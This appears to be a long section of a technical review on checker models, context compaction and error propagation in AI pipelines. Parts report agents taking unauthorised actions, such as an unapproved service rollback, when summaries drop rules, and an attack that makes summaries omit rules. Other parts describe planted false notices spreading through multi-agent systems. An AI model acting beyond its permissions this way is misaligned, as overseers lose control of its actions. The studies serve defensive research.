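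The small scorer gives a score after every turn and shows which signal raised it, but on this evidence a safety model that reads the whole transcript detects more. None of the comparisons used a safety model that reads one turn at a time, so the study doesn't measure how many of these conversations an ordinary turn-by-turn check would miss.

### Harmful content under a false-alarm limit

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares content checkers by how many violations each catches when it may flag at most 5% of safe items. F1 is the more usual measure, and Nasarian and colleagues used it for CareGuardAI's hallucination scorer, but two checkers with the same F1 can produce very different amounts of work for reviewers.

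Suppose a test set has 500 harmful and 500 safe requests. Checker A catches 400 of the harmful ones and flags 5 safe ones. Checker B catches 480 and flags 106 safe ones. Both have an F1 of 88.4%. In a log of 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, A would send about 990 safe requests for review and B about 21,000. A team that can read only a few thousand requests couldn't use B unless a higher threshold removed most of the false alarms and still caught most of the harmful requests.

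Iris Content Guard, made by the AI company Reflection, gives scores that allow such an adjustment. It reads the earlier conversation and a user's request, with or without the assistant's response, and returns only 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. The developers started from their own language model, kept 18 of its 32 layers and trained it on about 167,000 records. A panel of language models had labelled 60,361 of these, and a larger trained model supplied target scores for the rest. The panel agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. The finished model has 28.7 billion parameters but uses only 3.2 billion to process each token, or piece of text.

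The table compares Iris with the model closest to it in F1 on each task.

| Task and model | F1 | Violations caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, Iris | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Requests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 46.6% |
| Responses, Iris | 89.0% | 93.2% |
| Responses, GLM-5.3-Flash | 81.3% | 48.3% |

DeepSeek and GLM are general-purpose models that received the safety policy in a prompt and reasoned before giving a verdict. Ovalle and colleagues scored each verdict by the probability the model assigned to it. Most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so mistaken flags scored about the same as correct ones, and a threshold strict enough to meet the 5% limit also removed many correct flags. Asking these models for a numerical rating might have spread the scores out more. The best competitors under the limit were other models, which caught 66.1% of harmful requests and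 65.7% of harmful responses.

Another model did better than Iris in some categories. On requests about chemical weapons, Iris caught 61.1% and the best other model caught 65.6%. Iris also trailed slightly on cyberattacks and illegal activities. The main test set is the developers' own and follows the policy Iris was trained on. The developers also chose each model's threshold on that test set, so a threshold that gives 5% false alarms there may give more or fewer elsewhere. Ovalle and colleagues advise users to set the threshold on a labelled sample of their own conversations.

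At a true false-positive rate of 5%, Iris would catch 786 of the 1,000 harmful requests in the log of 100,000 and wrongly flag 4,950 of the 99,000 safe ones. That many false flags may be tolerable for reviewing logs, which Iris was designed for, but not for blocking live replies. Because Iris learned its policy in training, a shop cannot add its 14-day refund rule by editing a prompt, as it could with a prompted checker.

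### Reasoning steps that the evidence does not support

An answer can be correct even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) trained a verifier that checks each reasoning step while the generator is still working. The tasks are questions that require facts from several passages, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Each step must be a triple of two things and the relation between them. For this question, the first step could be (film, directed by, person) and the second (person, born in, city).

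The verifier receives the question, ten passages and the steps so far. It checks first for structural faults, such as a loop or a step unconnected to the previous ones, then for names and relations missing from the passages, and then for relations that are wrong. It outputs either "valid" or an error type with an explanation and advice on how to fix the step. The generator can retry up to three times.

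Kwon and colleagues built the training set by having a larger model find chains of reasoning that the passages fully supported, and then plant errors in some of them. They trained a first verifier on these examples and found that it made mistakes such as confusing similar names and mishandling comparisons of numbers. They then added 848 harder cases aimed at such mistakes, bringing the training set to about 11,500 examples. The added cases raised the accuracy of the final answers by 2.9 points on average and by 4.2 points on MuSiQue, the test with the longest chains of reasoning.

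Kwon and colleagues tested the verifier with five generators of 4 to 14 billion parameters on 3,000 questions. Average accuracy was 76.7% with no checking, 75.2% when each generator checked its own steps and 85.6% with the verifier. The team had trained the verifier from Qwen3-8B, which was also one of the generators. As a generator, Qwen3-8B scored 80.6% with no checking, 77.5% when it checked its own steps and 86.3% with the verifier. The verifier was no larger than the generator in that comparison, so the improvement must have come from the verifier's training and the form of its feedback.

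The verifier's advice helped more than its explanations. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, accuracy was 77.9% when the verifier only explained what was wrong and 85.4% when it only advised how to fix it. Two stronger generators, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, gained 3.0 and 3.3 points, but each test had only 100 questions. GPT-5.4 mini did slightly worse on MuSiQue with the verifier than without it.

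These results measure the final answers, so they do not show how often the verifier missed a bad step or rejected a good one. The questions also suited the method, because Kwon and colleagues had removed the 3–14% of questions for which they could find no fully supported chain of reasoning.

### Verdicts that survive the loss of their evidence

A checker that receives evidence may still answer from what it learned in training. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They gave a model a claim, such as "Queen is a British rock band formed in London", and a set of numbered sentences. The model decided whether the sentences supported or refuted the claim and cited the ones it used. The researchers then deleted the cited sentences and asked again. A model that depends on the evidence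 should now answer that there isn't enough information. For the Queen claim, Llama-3.1-8B kept its verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence.

The share of accuracy retained is a₁/a₀, where a₀ is the accuracy before the deletion and a₁ is the accuracy after it. This share should be close to zero for a checker that relies on its evidence. The table gives results on FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia.

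| Model | Accuracy | Share retained without the cited evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with evidence removed | 95.7% | 0.9% |

Some of the retained accuracy may be legitimate, because other sentences can also support the claim. Deng and colleagues therefore repeated the deletion three more times. Gemini then retained less than 2% of its accuracy, but Llama still retained 32%.

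Ordinary fine-tuning made Llama much more accurate but much less dependent on the evidence. Every training example included sufficient evidence, so the model never learned to change its verdict when the evidence was missing. Deng and colleagues' method, REAL, trains the model on each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without it, and the correct answer without it is "not enough information". This nearly eliminated the model's tendency to keep its verdict without evidence on FEVER. On three other sets of claims, the model retained less than 8% of its accuracy when the evidence was removed. However, REAL was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on claims about climate, at 74.9% compared with 84.5%. The tests also excluded claims that lacked sufficient evidence from the start.

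A pipeline is most vulnerable to this fault when its own facts differ from common ones. If many shops allow 30 days for refunds, a fact checker might approve a refund on day 23 even when given the shop's 14-day rule. CareGuardAI's scorers look nothing up, so they can rely only on learned knowledge. A company could easily run Deng and colleagues' test on any fact checker before relying on it, since the test only requires deleting the cited sentences and running the checker again.

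### From CriticGPT to later code reviewers

Two years earlier, OpenAI had trained CriticGPT on planted errors. This GPT-4-family model, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), reads a programming question and an answer and comments on faults in the code. Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had found it in a review. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning. Critics trained without the planted bugs did much worse in automated tests, probably because people found it harder to agree on which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

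CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers from the same pool, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. With a suitable prompt, ChatGPT also caught more than the reviewers, but fewer than CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times more computation in its initial training to match CriticGPT. When the mistakes were ChatGPT's own rather than inserted, raters preferred the model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

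The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, reviewers agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second person gave "flawless" answers a substantially lower rating 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

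CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Critiques with more points included more real bugs but also more invented ones. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques and chose one by its predicted quality plus an adjustable bonus for each comment. A larger bonus led to fewer missed bugs and more invented ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. Most of the code samples were short, and none required looking through several files.

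*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's later reviewer, which works on whole projects. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that it reviews every code change proposed inside OpenAI and that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive. Its reviews were much better when it could see the whole project rather than only the changed lines. According to *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), ZenML's summary of OpenAI's work, the reviewer can also run code, and OpenAI accepted missing some bugs to keep false alarms low. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. These figures indicate that developers find many comments useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. The reviewer and the code generator are part of the same model, so they may well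 share blind spots.

Review models still invent bugs often enough that other teams build tools to check their comments. *ConceptRM* (2026) proposes a trained filter for review comments, because developers tire of them when many are false or trivial. *HalluJudge* (2026) tested prompted models that look for comments the code does not support, using projects at the software company Atlassian. The best prompting methods had a precision and recall of about 0.85, so they missed about 15% of the unsupported comments, and about 15% of their flags were mistaken. Combining several reviews can also help, although it did not improve Mohammadi's refund checker. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a study of 1,000 code changes in which combining reviews raised F1 by up to 44%.

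### What size and training each contribute

Models of 4 to 8 billion parameters can do a narrow checking job well if the text they receive contains the information they need and their training examples are sound. Flawed training examples reduced performance in two studies. Wang and colleagues checked each generated conversation against the constraints used to write it. When they checked only the finished conversation instead, more wrong labels got through and the detector's catch rate fell from 84.1% to 24.4%. When Kwon and colleagues added 5,300 training examples whose reasoning the passages did not fully support, accuracy dropped by 2.6 points.

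Model size also affects performance, but less predictably. With the same training data, Qwen3.5 models of 4 and 9 billion parameters were substantially better at finding contradictions than those of 0.8 and 2 billion. Two older models with 8 billion parameters caught over 90% of conflicts in several runs but had a lower F1 than the 4-billion model, which suggests that they raised too many false alarms. Among the safety models that read whole conversations, the one with 600 million parameters did far better on human-written examples than the one with a billion. No size tested here made up for gaps in training data, and the clearest evidence is the session scorer's failures on new types of risk.

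Small critics have more trouble when they must work out the solution themselves. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained critics with 8 billion parameters to advise larger coding agents, and these critics worked better when trained to give only general guidance. The large model that served as their teacher did better with detailed advice, which helped one coding agent solve 40.6% of its tasks, compared with 26.8% with the teacher's general guidance. But in a test with Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic, in 23 of 50 tasks more than 30% of the lines in the submitted code came directly from the critic, so it was doing part of the agent's work. SAFE's verifier, also with 8 billion parameters, could give specific advice because the passages contained the facts needed to correct each step.

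## Experiments on what a model does with its conversation history

A small checker's ability to catch errors depends on the text it receives, and the quality of the reply may also depend on the text given to the synthesiser, the model that writes it. Withholding the transcript from the synthesiser, as in the refund example, makes sense only if something in the transcript causes errors. Since 2025, several teams have tested whether it does by giving models the same task with different versions of the conversation.

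### One task, given whole or in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split ordinary test questions into pieces they call shards. In one question, a boy named Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and rewords each shard to fit the conversation. The model under test can answer or ask a question at any point, and the conversation ends when it gives a correct answer or the shards run out. A model that answers wrongly before the last shard can therefore try again, but it gets only one attempt when it sees the whole question at once.

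Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on 600 instructions in six kinds of task, including Python functions, database queries and maths problems. They ran each version ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. Splitting an instruction across messages lowered scores by 39% on average. To check whether the rewording caused the drop, they also put all the shards into a single message as a bulleted list. The models then kept 95.1% of their original scores, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over several messages. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two messages were enough to lower scores. The exception was translation, which both models did about as well in instalments as all at once, probably because a new sentence rarely changes how the earlier ones should read.

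Repeated runs separated what a model can do from how consistently it does it. For each instruction, aptitude is the 90th percentile of the model's scores, P₉₀, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, P₉₀ − P₁₀. A model that solves the snowball problem in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it succeeds in only six, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability rises to 100. When instructions came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could usually still do the tasks, but their success depended much more on how a particular conversation went. Turning off the random choice of words cut GPT-4o's unreliability to 2.8 points on whole instructions but left it at about 30 points in split conversations, where one different word early on can change everything that follows.

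Two more tests repeated what the user had already said. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| Version of the conversation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All shards in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One shard per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One new shard per message, with all earlier shards repeated | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One shard per message, then a final message repeating them all | 76.6 | 66.5 |

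The second and last rows are the most useful for judging the pipeline. In both, the last message contains everything the model needs. They differ only in whether the model also sees the earlier conversation, which lowered GPT-4o's score by 14 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 18. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own earlier attempts. But this comparison doesn't separate the harm caused by the model's replies from the harm caused by the user's scattered messages. The single-message score is also a generous estimate of what a synthesiser could achieve, because the workers may not record every requirement correctly.

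Newer models lose less accuracy when an instruction is split across turns, but the loss is still substantial. Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10–20%. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the experiment with five models, scoring answers from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. Grok scored highest on whole instructions but did not have the smallest loss. Letting a model search for evidence doesn't remove the problem either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna's answer score still fell by 5.4 points with search.

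*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a training method that recovered 75–100% of the loss. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep a compact running memory instead of rereading a growing transcript. These models beat ones trained on the full history, even when both received the full history in the test. A generator trained this way would gain less from a pipeline that withholds the transcript.

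### Removing the model's own replies

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, kept the user's messages and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with a placeholder. On the split maths problems, this recovered part of the lost accuracy. The team read the recovered cases and found that the model's earlier replies had often confused it. In one case, it had invented a detail early on and carried it through several turns to a wrong answer.

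Huang and colleagues then repeated the experiment on real chats with four models, using GPT-5 to compare the answers. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, or better. Removing the replies altogether lowered quality modestly, and deleting the user's earlier messages as well lowered it substantially. Removing the replies did little harm partly because 36.4% of the later user messages made sense on their own. Other messages depended on an earlier reply, as when one user asked for citations and then wrote "The second one is not working".

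Huang and colleagues also counted errors that carried over from one reply to the next. For example, a user asked for code to plot data with one method, UMAP, and later asked for code using another, t-SNE. The model kept a distance setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. A checking model flagged carried-over errors in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14.3%. In 96 of those cases, the researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the checking model no longer flagged any errors of this kind. This suggests that length alone did not cause them. But the result was almost certain, because an error cannot carry over from a reply that has been removed.

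Li and colleagues ran a larger test with less encouraging results. They took finished conversations in which the instructions had come in pieces, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577. Splitting the instructions had lowered the five models' scores by about 0.186 on average, so replacing the earlier replies recovered roughly a seventh of the loss.

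Results varied widely around that average. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software tools but fell by 0.133 on coding, perhaps because earlier replies contained code worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149, while the other four models improved. The effect on maths was small, although the problems came from the same collection that Huang and colleagues had used with other models.

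On tasks with a right or wrong answer, editing the conversation history fixed 303 of 595 failures and turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these answers would probably have changed on any second attempt. To check this, Li and colleagues took 40 conversations in which Qwen3-14B had done badly and compared its answers using the edited history with second attempts using the original. The answers using the edited history scored 0.358 higher, so retrying alone doesn't explain the improvement, but the figure applies only to conversations that had already gone wrong.

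Deleting only the harmful replies would be better, if a system could identify them. In 237 conversations that had gone badly, Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement helped in 64% of the conversations. On average, though, 58% of the replacements made no difference and 11% made the result worse. A reply's position in the conversation was a poor predictor of whether it was harmful. The method also requires the final score, so a live assistant couldn't use it to choose which replies to drop.

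Both teams kept the user's messages in these tests. The pipeline in the refund example also removes the user's messages, and Huang and colleagues' results show how harmful that is when nothing replaces them. Whether withholding the transcript helps therefore depends largely on what the synthesiser receives instead.

### Shorter, structured or verified

A replacement for the transcript can be shorter, better organised or more accurate without being all three. Suppose the assistant in the refund example answers too soon, accepting the customer's statement that the headphones came last Thursday and telling her that she qualifies for a refund. She asks when the money will arrive, and the software then compresses the conversation.

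*Shortening* replaces the transcript with less text. A summary might read, "Headphones arrived last Thursday and are faulty. Refund agreed. Customer asks about payment." This omits the customer's Monday message, in which she said the headphones were delivered three weeks ago, and the shop's rule that a late refund needs a manager's approval. The assistant's mistake now looks like a fact, and a later model that sees only the summary cannot detect the conflict.

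*Structuring* sorts the same content into fields, such as "delivery: last Thursday", "condition: faulty" and "refund: agreed". Some service agents keep a record like this beside the transcript. It is easier to update than a paragraph, but in this case it is just as wrong. A field for the manager's approval would at least show that the approval is missing.

*Verifying* compares each entry with evidence, and the term can reasonably cover two different checks. A source check tests whether a message supports the entry, so the delivery date "last Thursday" passes because the customer wrote it. A fact check compares the entry with the carrier's record, so the same date fails because the record shows delivery was 23 days ago.

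### Conditions that summaries drop

Summaries written by current models lose some of the rules the models were given. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents whose work is too long for the model to read at once. When the conversation reaches a set length, the software has the model summarise it and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. In one test, agents had to rebuild an existing program without copying it, using the internet or basing their version on it. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

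Losing the rules hardly changed the agents' scores. For the two models with the largest context windows (the amount of text a model can read at once), summarizing earlier and more often made no measurable difference to task performance. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. The test of lost rules used just two programs, so the rates are uncertain, but Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in real coding sessions. Summaries there dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An evaluation that measures only whether the agent finishes its task would miss most of these losses.

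*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a summary of the conversation history omits a rule. In one simulated task, an agent prepares to return a faulty online service to an earlier version but must wait for the release owner's approval before making the change. When given the researchers' summary, which kept the goal and the version to restore but left out the approval requirement, the agent made the change without permission in all 25 runs. It never did so with the full history.

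The researchers repeated the comparison in three other settings, with five models and 100 runs of each version. Agents took unauthorised actions in 87% of the runs with a summary that left out the rules, and in none of the runs with the full history or a summary that kept the rules. The 87% is a high estimate because the researchers had chosen the four settings with the highest violation rates. For customer refunds, the rate was 48% without the rules and zero with them. In an earlier part of the study with six other settings, agents that could see every rule still broke a rule in 9% of the runs that gave them an opportunity.

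Ying and colleagues removed the rules deliberately, so their figures measure the effect of losing a rule but not how often summaries omit one. Salle and colleagues measured that frequency, but in a different setting. Both results support keeping rules outside the text that the software summarises. *Governance Decay* (2026) recommends this and calls it "constraint pinning". The paper also describes an attack that manipulates the summary into omitting a legitimate rule. *Slipstream* (2026) proposes checking the summary against the record of what the agent did.

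### Condensing a chat more carefully

In *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026), after every four exchanges, a model rewrites them as one shorter exchange, rather than an ordinary summary, while the chat continues. Its prompt contains worked examples of what to copy word for word, what to combine and what to omit. A simple rule prevents this rewriting if the user has supplied more than 1,000 tokens of text and the assistant's replies keep returning to the same material.

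Across ten sets of conversations, the method used significantly less text (p = 0.009) but did not change performance significantly (p = 0.118). On the split maths problems, it cut the average history from 1,260 to 354 tokens, and accuracy went from 83.5% to 84.8%. Tool-call accuracy rose from 81.1% to 86.8%. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 92.2% on a test of remembering earlier instructions, and ratings fell from 8.6 to 7.9 out of 10 on a test in which users explore a topic over several turns.

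Some of these differences are probably noise. Accuracy on database queries rose by 2.5 points even though the method shortened the average history only from 105 tokens to 104. The gains on maths and Python were about as small. Performance changed on only seven of the ten sets, which is too few to rule out a modest gain or loss. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the lower cost than for any improvement in the answers.

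The details of the method still mattered. Performance was worse with a plain request for a summary, and Singh and colleagues saw that these summaries often omitted important user instructions. The score for writing captions from tables fell from 0.18 to 0.09 without the rule that sometimes leaves the history alone. The method doesn't check whether the condensed text is true, so a false delivery date could pass through unchanged.

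### Memory that checks its sources

EGMemory, a memory system described in *Propose, Verify, Commit* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), checks each entry before saving it. Suppose a team has planned a review for 3 pm and Alice writes "4 pm instead". A model proposes an update, quotes the words that support it and names the earlier entry it replaces. Ordinary code then checks that the new value overlaps with the message's wording and that the earlier entry exists. If both checks pass, the system saves 4 pm as the current time and keeps 3 pm as an older version, linked to the new one. When someone later asks about the review, a model can follow that link to see both messages.

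EGMemory correctly answered 68.2% of the questions in GroupMemBench, which has 745 questions about a set of 120,000 group-chat messages. The best alternative, a single keyword search over the original messages, reached 45.5%. Lu and colleagues then removed one feature at a time. Limiting the model to one round of searching lowered accuracy by 7.9 points and hiding the links between versions lowered it by 5.0, but removing the source check lowered it by only 2.3.

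That last difference is about 17 questions. The score without the check, 65.9%, is within the full system's 95% confidence interval of 64.8% to 71.4%, so the check's benefit on this test is uncertain. Most of the system's advantage came from other features. The source check might matter more where a single false entry could trigger a payment, but this test only counts correct answers.

EGMemory was also worse at recognising when the record contained no answer, doing so on 79.1% of such questions, compared with 96.4% for the best alternative. Lu and colleagues suggest that the system keeps looking for evidence when it should decline to answer. At a refund desk, it could state a delivery date that nobody has confirmed. They also warn that overlapping words do not prove that an entry means the same as its source. Even a perfect check against the source would accept the customer's "last Thursday",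 because the customer did say it.

### Ledgers for a compliance checker

The full record may not be the best input for the checker at the end of a pipeline. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) used 900 logs of AI agents doing tasks such as handling email, booking travel and supporting phone customers. A model with 12 billion parameters read each log once and wrote a ledger, a factual account of the agent's actions and their results. The model did not see the rules the agent was supposed to follow and was told not to judge the agent. Later, the same model received the ledger and one rule, and rated how likely it was that the agent had broken that rule.

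The researchers compared using ledgers with having the model reread the full log for each rule. Prose ledgers were significantly more accurate on four of eight sets of rules, with no significant difference on the others. Checking eight rules with a ledger took 45,000–50,000 tokens per log, including writing the ledger, compared with 240,000 for rereading. Checking a single rule used slightly more tokens with a ledger, so ledgers saved tokens from the second rule onward.

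The ledger seems to help because it picks out the actions before the model judges them. When the model reread the full log but listed the relevant actions first, its accuracy did not differ significantly from the ledger method's. But it had to repeat this for every rule, reading about 30,000 tokens each time, compared with about 2,100 for a ledger check.

Ledgers with seven fixed sections were less accurate than prose ledgers on rules that combine several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user hasn't mentioned. The prose ledgers gave the recipient, amount or file beside the action in 71% of cases, compared with 30% for the ledgers with fixed sections. One ledger with fixed sections merged ten purchases into a single line and left out the amount needed to apply a spending limit.

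Ledgers performed worse than full logs when the evidence was in long file contents or the text of a message. In phone support, where customers could also use tools, ledgers often did not record who had done what, which caused false alarms. The method has no step for checking a ledger against its log, and any fact the ledger omits is unavailable to every later check. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the original logs and having a person read them before any serious decision.

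### Which comparison tests which change

The comparisons in the table come closer than the systems' overall scores to isolating the effect of a single change. The figures for ledgers are AUROC values.

| Comparison | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: "Acknowledged" written once, or repeated to match the original length | Length | Gains of 0.069 and 0.068 on 264 conversations |
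| Nagarajan and colleagues: prose ledger alone, or with the full action log added | Length and detail | 0.777 and 0.691 on rules that combine facts; 0.770 and 0.878 on computer use |
| Nagarajan and colleagues: prose ledger, or seven fixed sections | Structure | 0.777 and 0.705 on rules that combine facts |
| Lu and colleagues: with or without links between versions | Structure | 68.2% and 63.2% correct |
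| Lu and colleagues: with or without the source check | Verification against a message | 68.2% and 65.9% correct |
| Ying and colleagues: summary with or without the rules | Which content survives | 0% and 87% unauthorised actions |

Structuring the history helped when it linked a new value to the one it replaced, and hurt when fixed sections separated actions from their details. Adding the raw log to a ledger lowered accuracy on some rules even though no information was removed, which supports withholding raw text from a model that already has the relevant facts. On computer-use tasks, where the ledger had missed some relevant facts, adding the log helped.

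Verification has the least evidence behind it, although it is the reason for giving the synthesiser confirmed facts. Lu and colleagues tested only whether a message supported an entry. None of these experiments ran a direct test, which would give a writing model the same structured record twice, once with the customer's delivery date and once with the carrier's, and count the wrong promises in its replies.

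## Writing the final answer from checked worker outputs

The synthesiser receives a record produced by workers that also use one another's results. An early mistake can therefore cause errors in several later results before the synthesiser starts writing.

### How one early error reaches the reply

Suppose the intent classifier labels the customer's Wednesday message "delivery question" because it mentions when the headphones came. Because of that label, the risk rater gives a low rating, the fact checker looks up the parcel but not the refund policy, and the synthesiser writes a polite, accurate answer to the wrong question. A final checker that compares the draft with the structured state will find no conflict, because both contain the same mistake. A check right after the classifier could catch the mistake by comparing the label with the customer's message.

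Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a simple formula for the value of such checks. If n workers each make an error with probability p, and any error spoils the answer, the answer is wrong with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a coordinator catches a share d of the errors before combining the results, this falls to

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n.

With three workers that are each wrong 10% of the time and a coordinator that catches half the errors, the probability of at least one uncaught error falls from 27.1% to 14.3%. With four workers that are each wrong 5% of the time and a coordinator that catches 80% of errors, it falls from 18.5% to 3.9%. The formula assumes that workers err independently, that the coordinator catches every worker's errors equally often and that a caught error does no harm. It suits workers that run in parallel, but not cases like the mislabelled message,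 where one error made several results wrong at once.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how far a single error spreads by putting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions in six common multi-agent frameworks. In five of them, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some set-ups where an agent was assigned to review the work. In the two frameworks with a central coordinator, the notice reached all the agents when it started with the coordinator, but only 15.9% and 9.7% of them when it started with an ordinary worker. The intent classifier in the refund pipeline is more like the coordinator, because all the later steps depend on its label.

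These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary mistakes, because models are trained to follow their instructions. When the researchers instead put a bare false claim in an ordinary message, it reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in most settings.

Xie and colleagues also model the spread with an equation borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the error in round t. Then

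sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − r) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))],

where the product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. The model assumes that each of those agents has one independent chance per round, β, of passing the error on, and that an agent drops the error at a constant rate r. A rare error grows at first if βλ > r, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix recording which agents read which. For five agents that all read one another, λ is 4, so with a recovery rate of 10% an error spreads if β is above 2.5%.

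In a one-way pipeline with no loops, λ is zero and the condition never holds, but an error can still travel from one end to the other. The fitted β for chains of agents was 0.92, so an error would pass through three successive handoffs 78% of the time. The chance of stopping an error at each handoff therefore matters more for a pipeline than the threshold does. Xie and colleagues fitted β and r to each set of observed curves, so the close fit shows that the equation can describe how errors spread, but not that it can predict it.

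Their remedy is a checking layer between agents that splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the confirmed ones pass, and claims that contradict them go back to the sender with the conflicting evidence. The layer looks up the remaining claims or forwards them marked as uncertain, depending on how strict the operator wants it to be. It kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

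### VeriMAP's tests for each subtask

A checker given only its own subtask may lack information about what later steps need. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with VeriMAP, a system in which the planner writes the tests. The planner, GPT-4.1 in the main experiments, divides a task into subtasks, names each subtask's inputs and outputs, and writes several tests for each subtask. GPT-4o-mini carries out the subtasks without access to the original request.

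Some tests are short Python programs. In the refund case, a program could check that the number of days since delivery matches the carrier's date. Others are plain-language instructions for a judging model, such as "confirm that the summary names the policy clause that applies". A subtask fails if any of its tests fails. The worker then receives the program's error message or the judge's explanation and tries again. If the subtask still fails after three attempts, the planner analyzes the failure and writes a new plan, up to a default limit of five rounds.

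Xu and colleagues tested VeriMAP on questions that require information from several news articles (MultiHopRAG), two sets of programming tasks, school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (Olympiads). They compared it with single agents with the same tools, a planner and workers without checks, and a version in which a general checker judged each result against the subtask's instructions.

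| System | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4o-mini agent | 61.2% | 81.1% | 27.0% | 90.0% | 25.0% |
| One GPT-4.1 agent | 68.4% | 90.2% | 36.5% | 91.8% | 40.8% |
| Plan, no checks | 67.0% | 78.9% | 28.4% | 57.2% | 21.4% |
| Plan, general checker | 77.6% | 89.0% | 28.4% | 87.0% | 29.0% |
| VeriMAP, one pass | 75.4% | 91.2% | 31.1% | 89.2% | 32.0% |
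| VeriMAP | 78.2% | 93.9% | 40.5% | 93.6% | 41.2% |

Dividing the work without checking it sharply lowered accuracy on GSM8K, where GPT-4o-mini solved 90.0% of the problems alone but only 57.2% when it carried out GPT-4.1's plans. A general checker recovered most of that loss, and VeriMAP recovered all of it. VeriMAP's advantage over a single GPT-4.1 agent was much smaller, at 9.8 points on MultiHopRAG, 4.1 on BigCodeBench-Hard (about three of its 74 tasks), and 0.4 on Olympiads.

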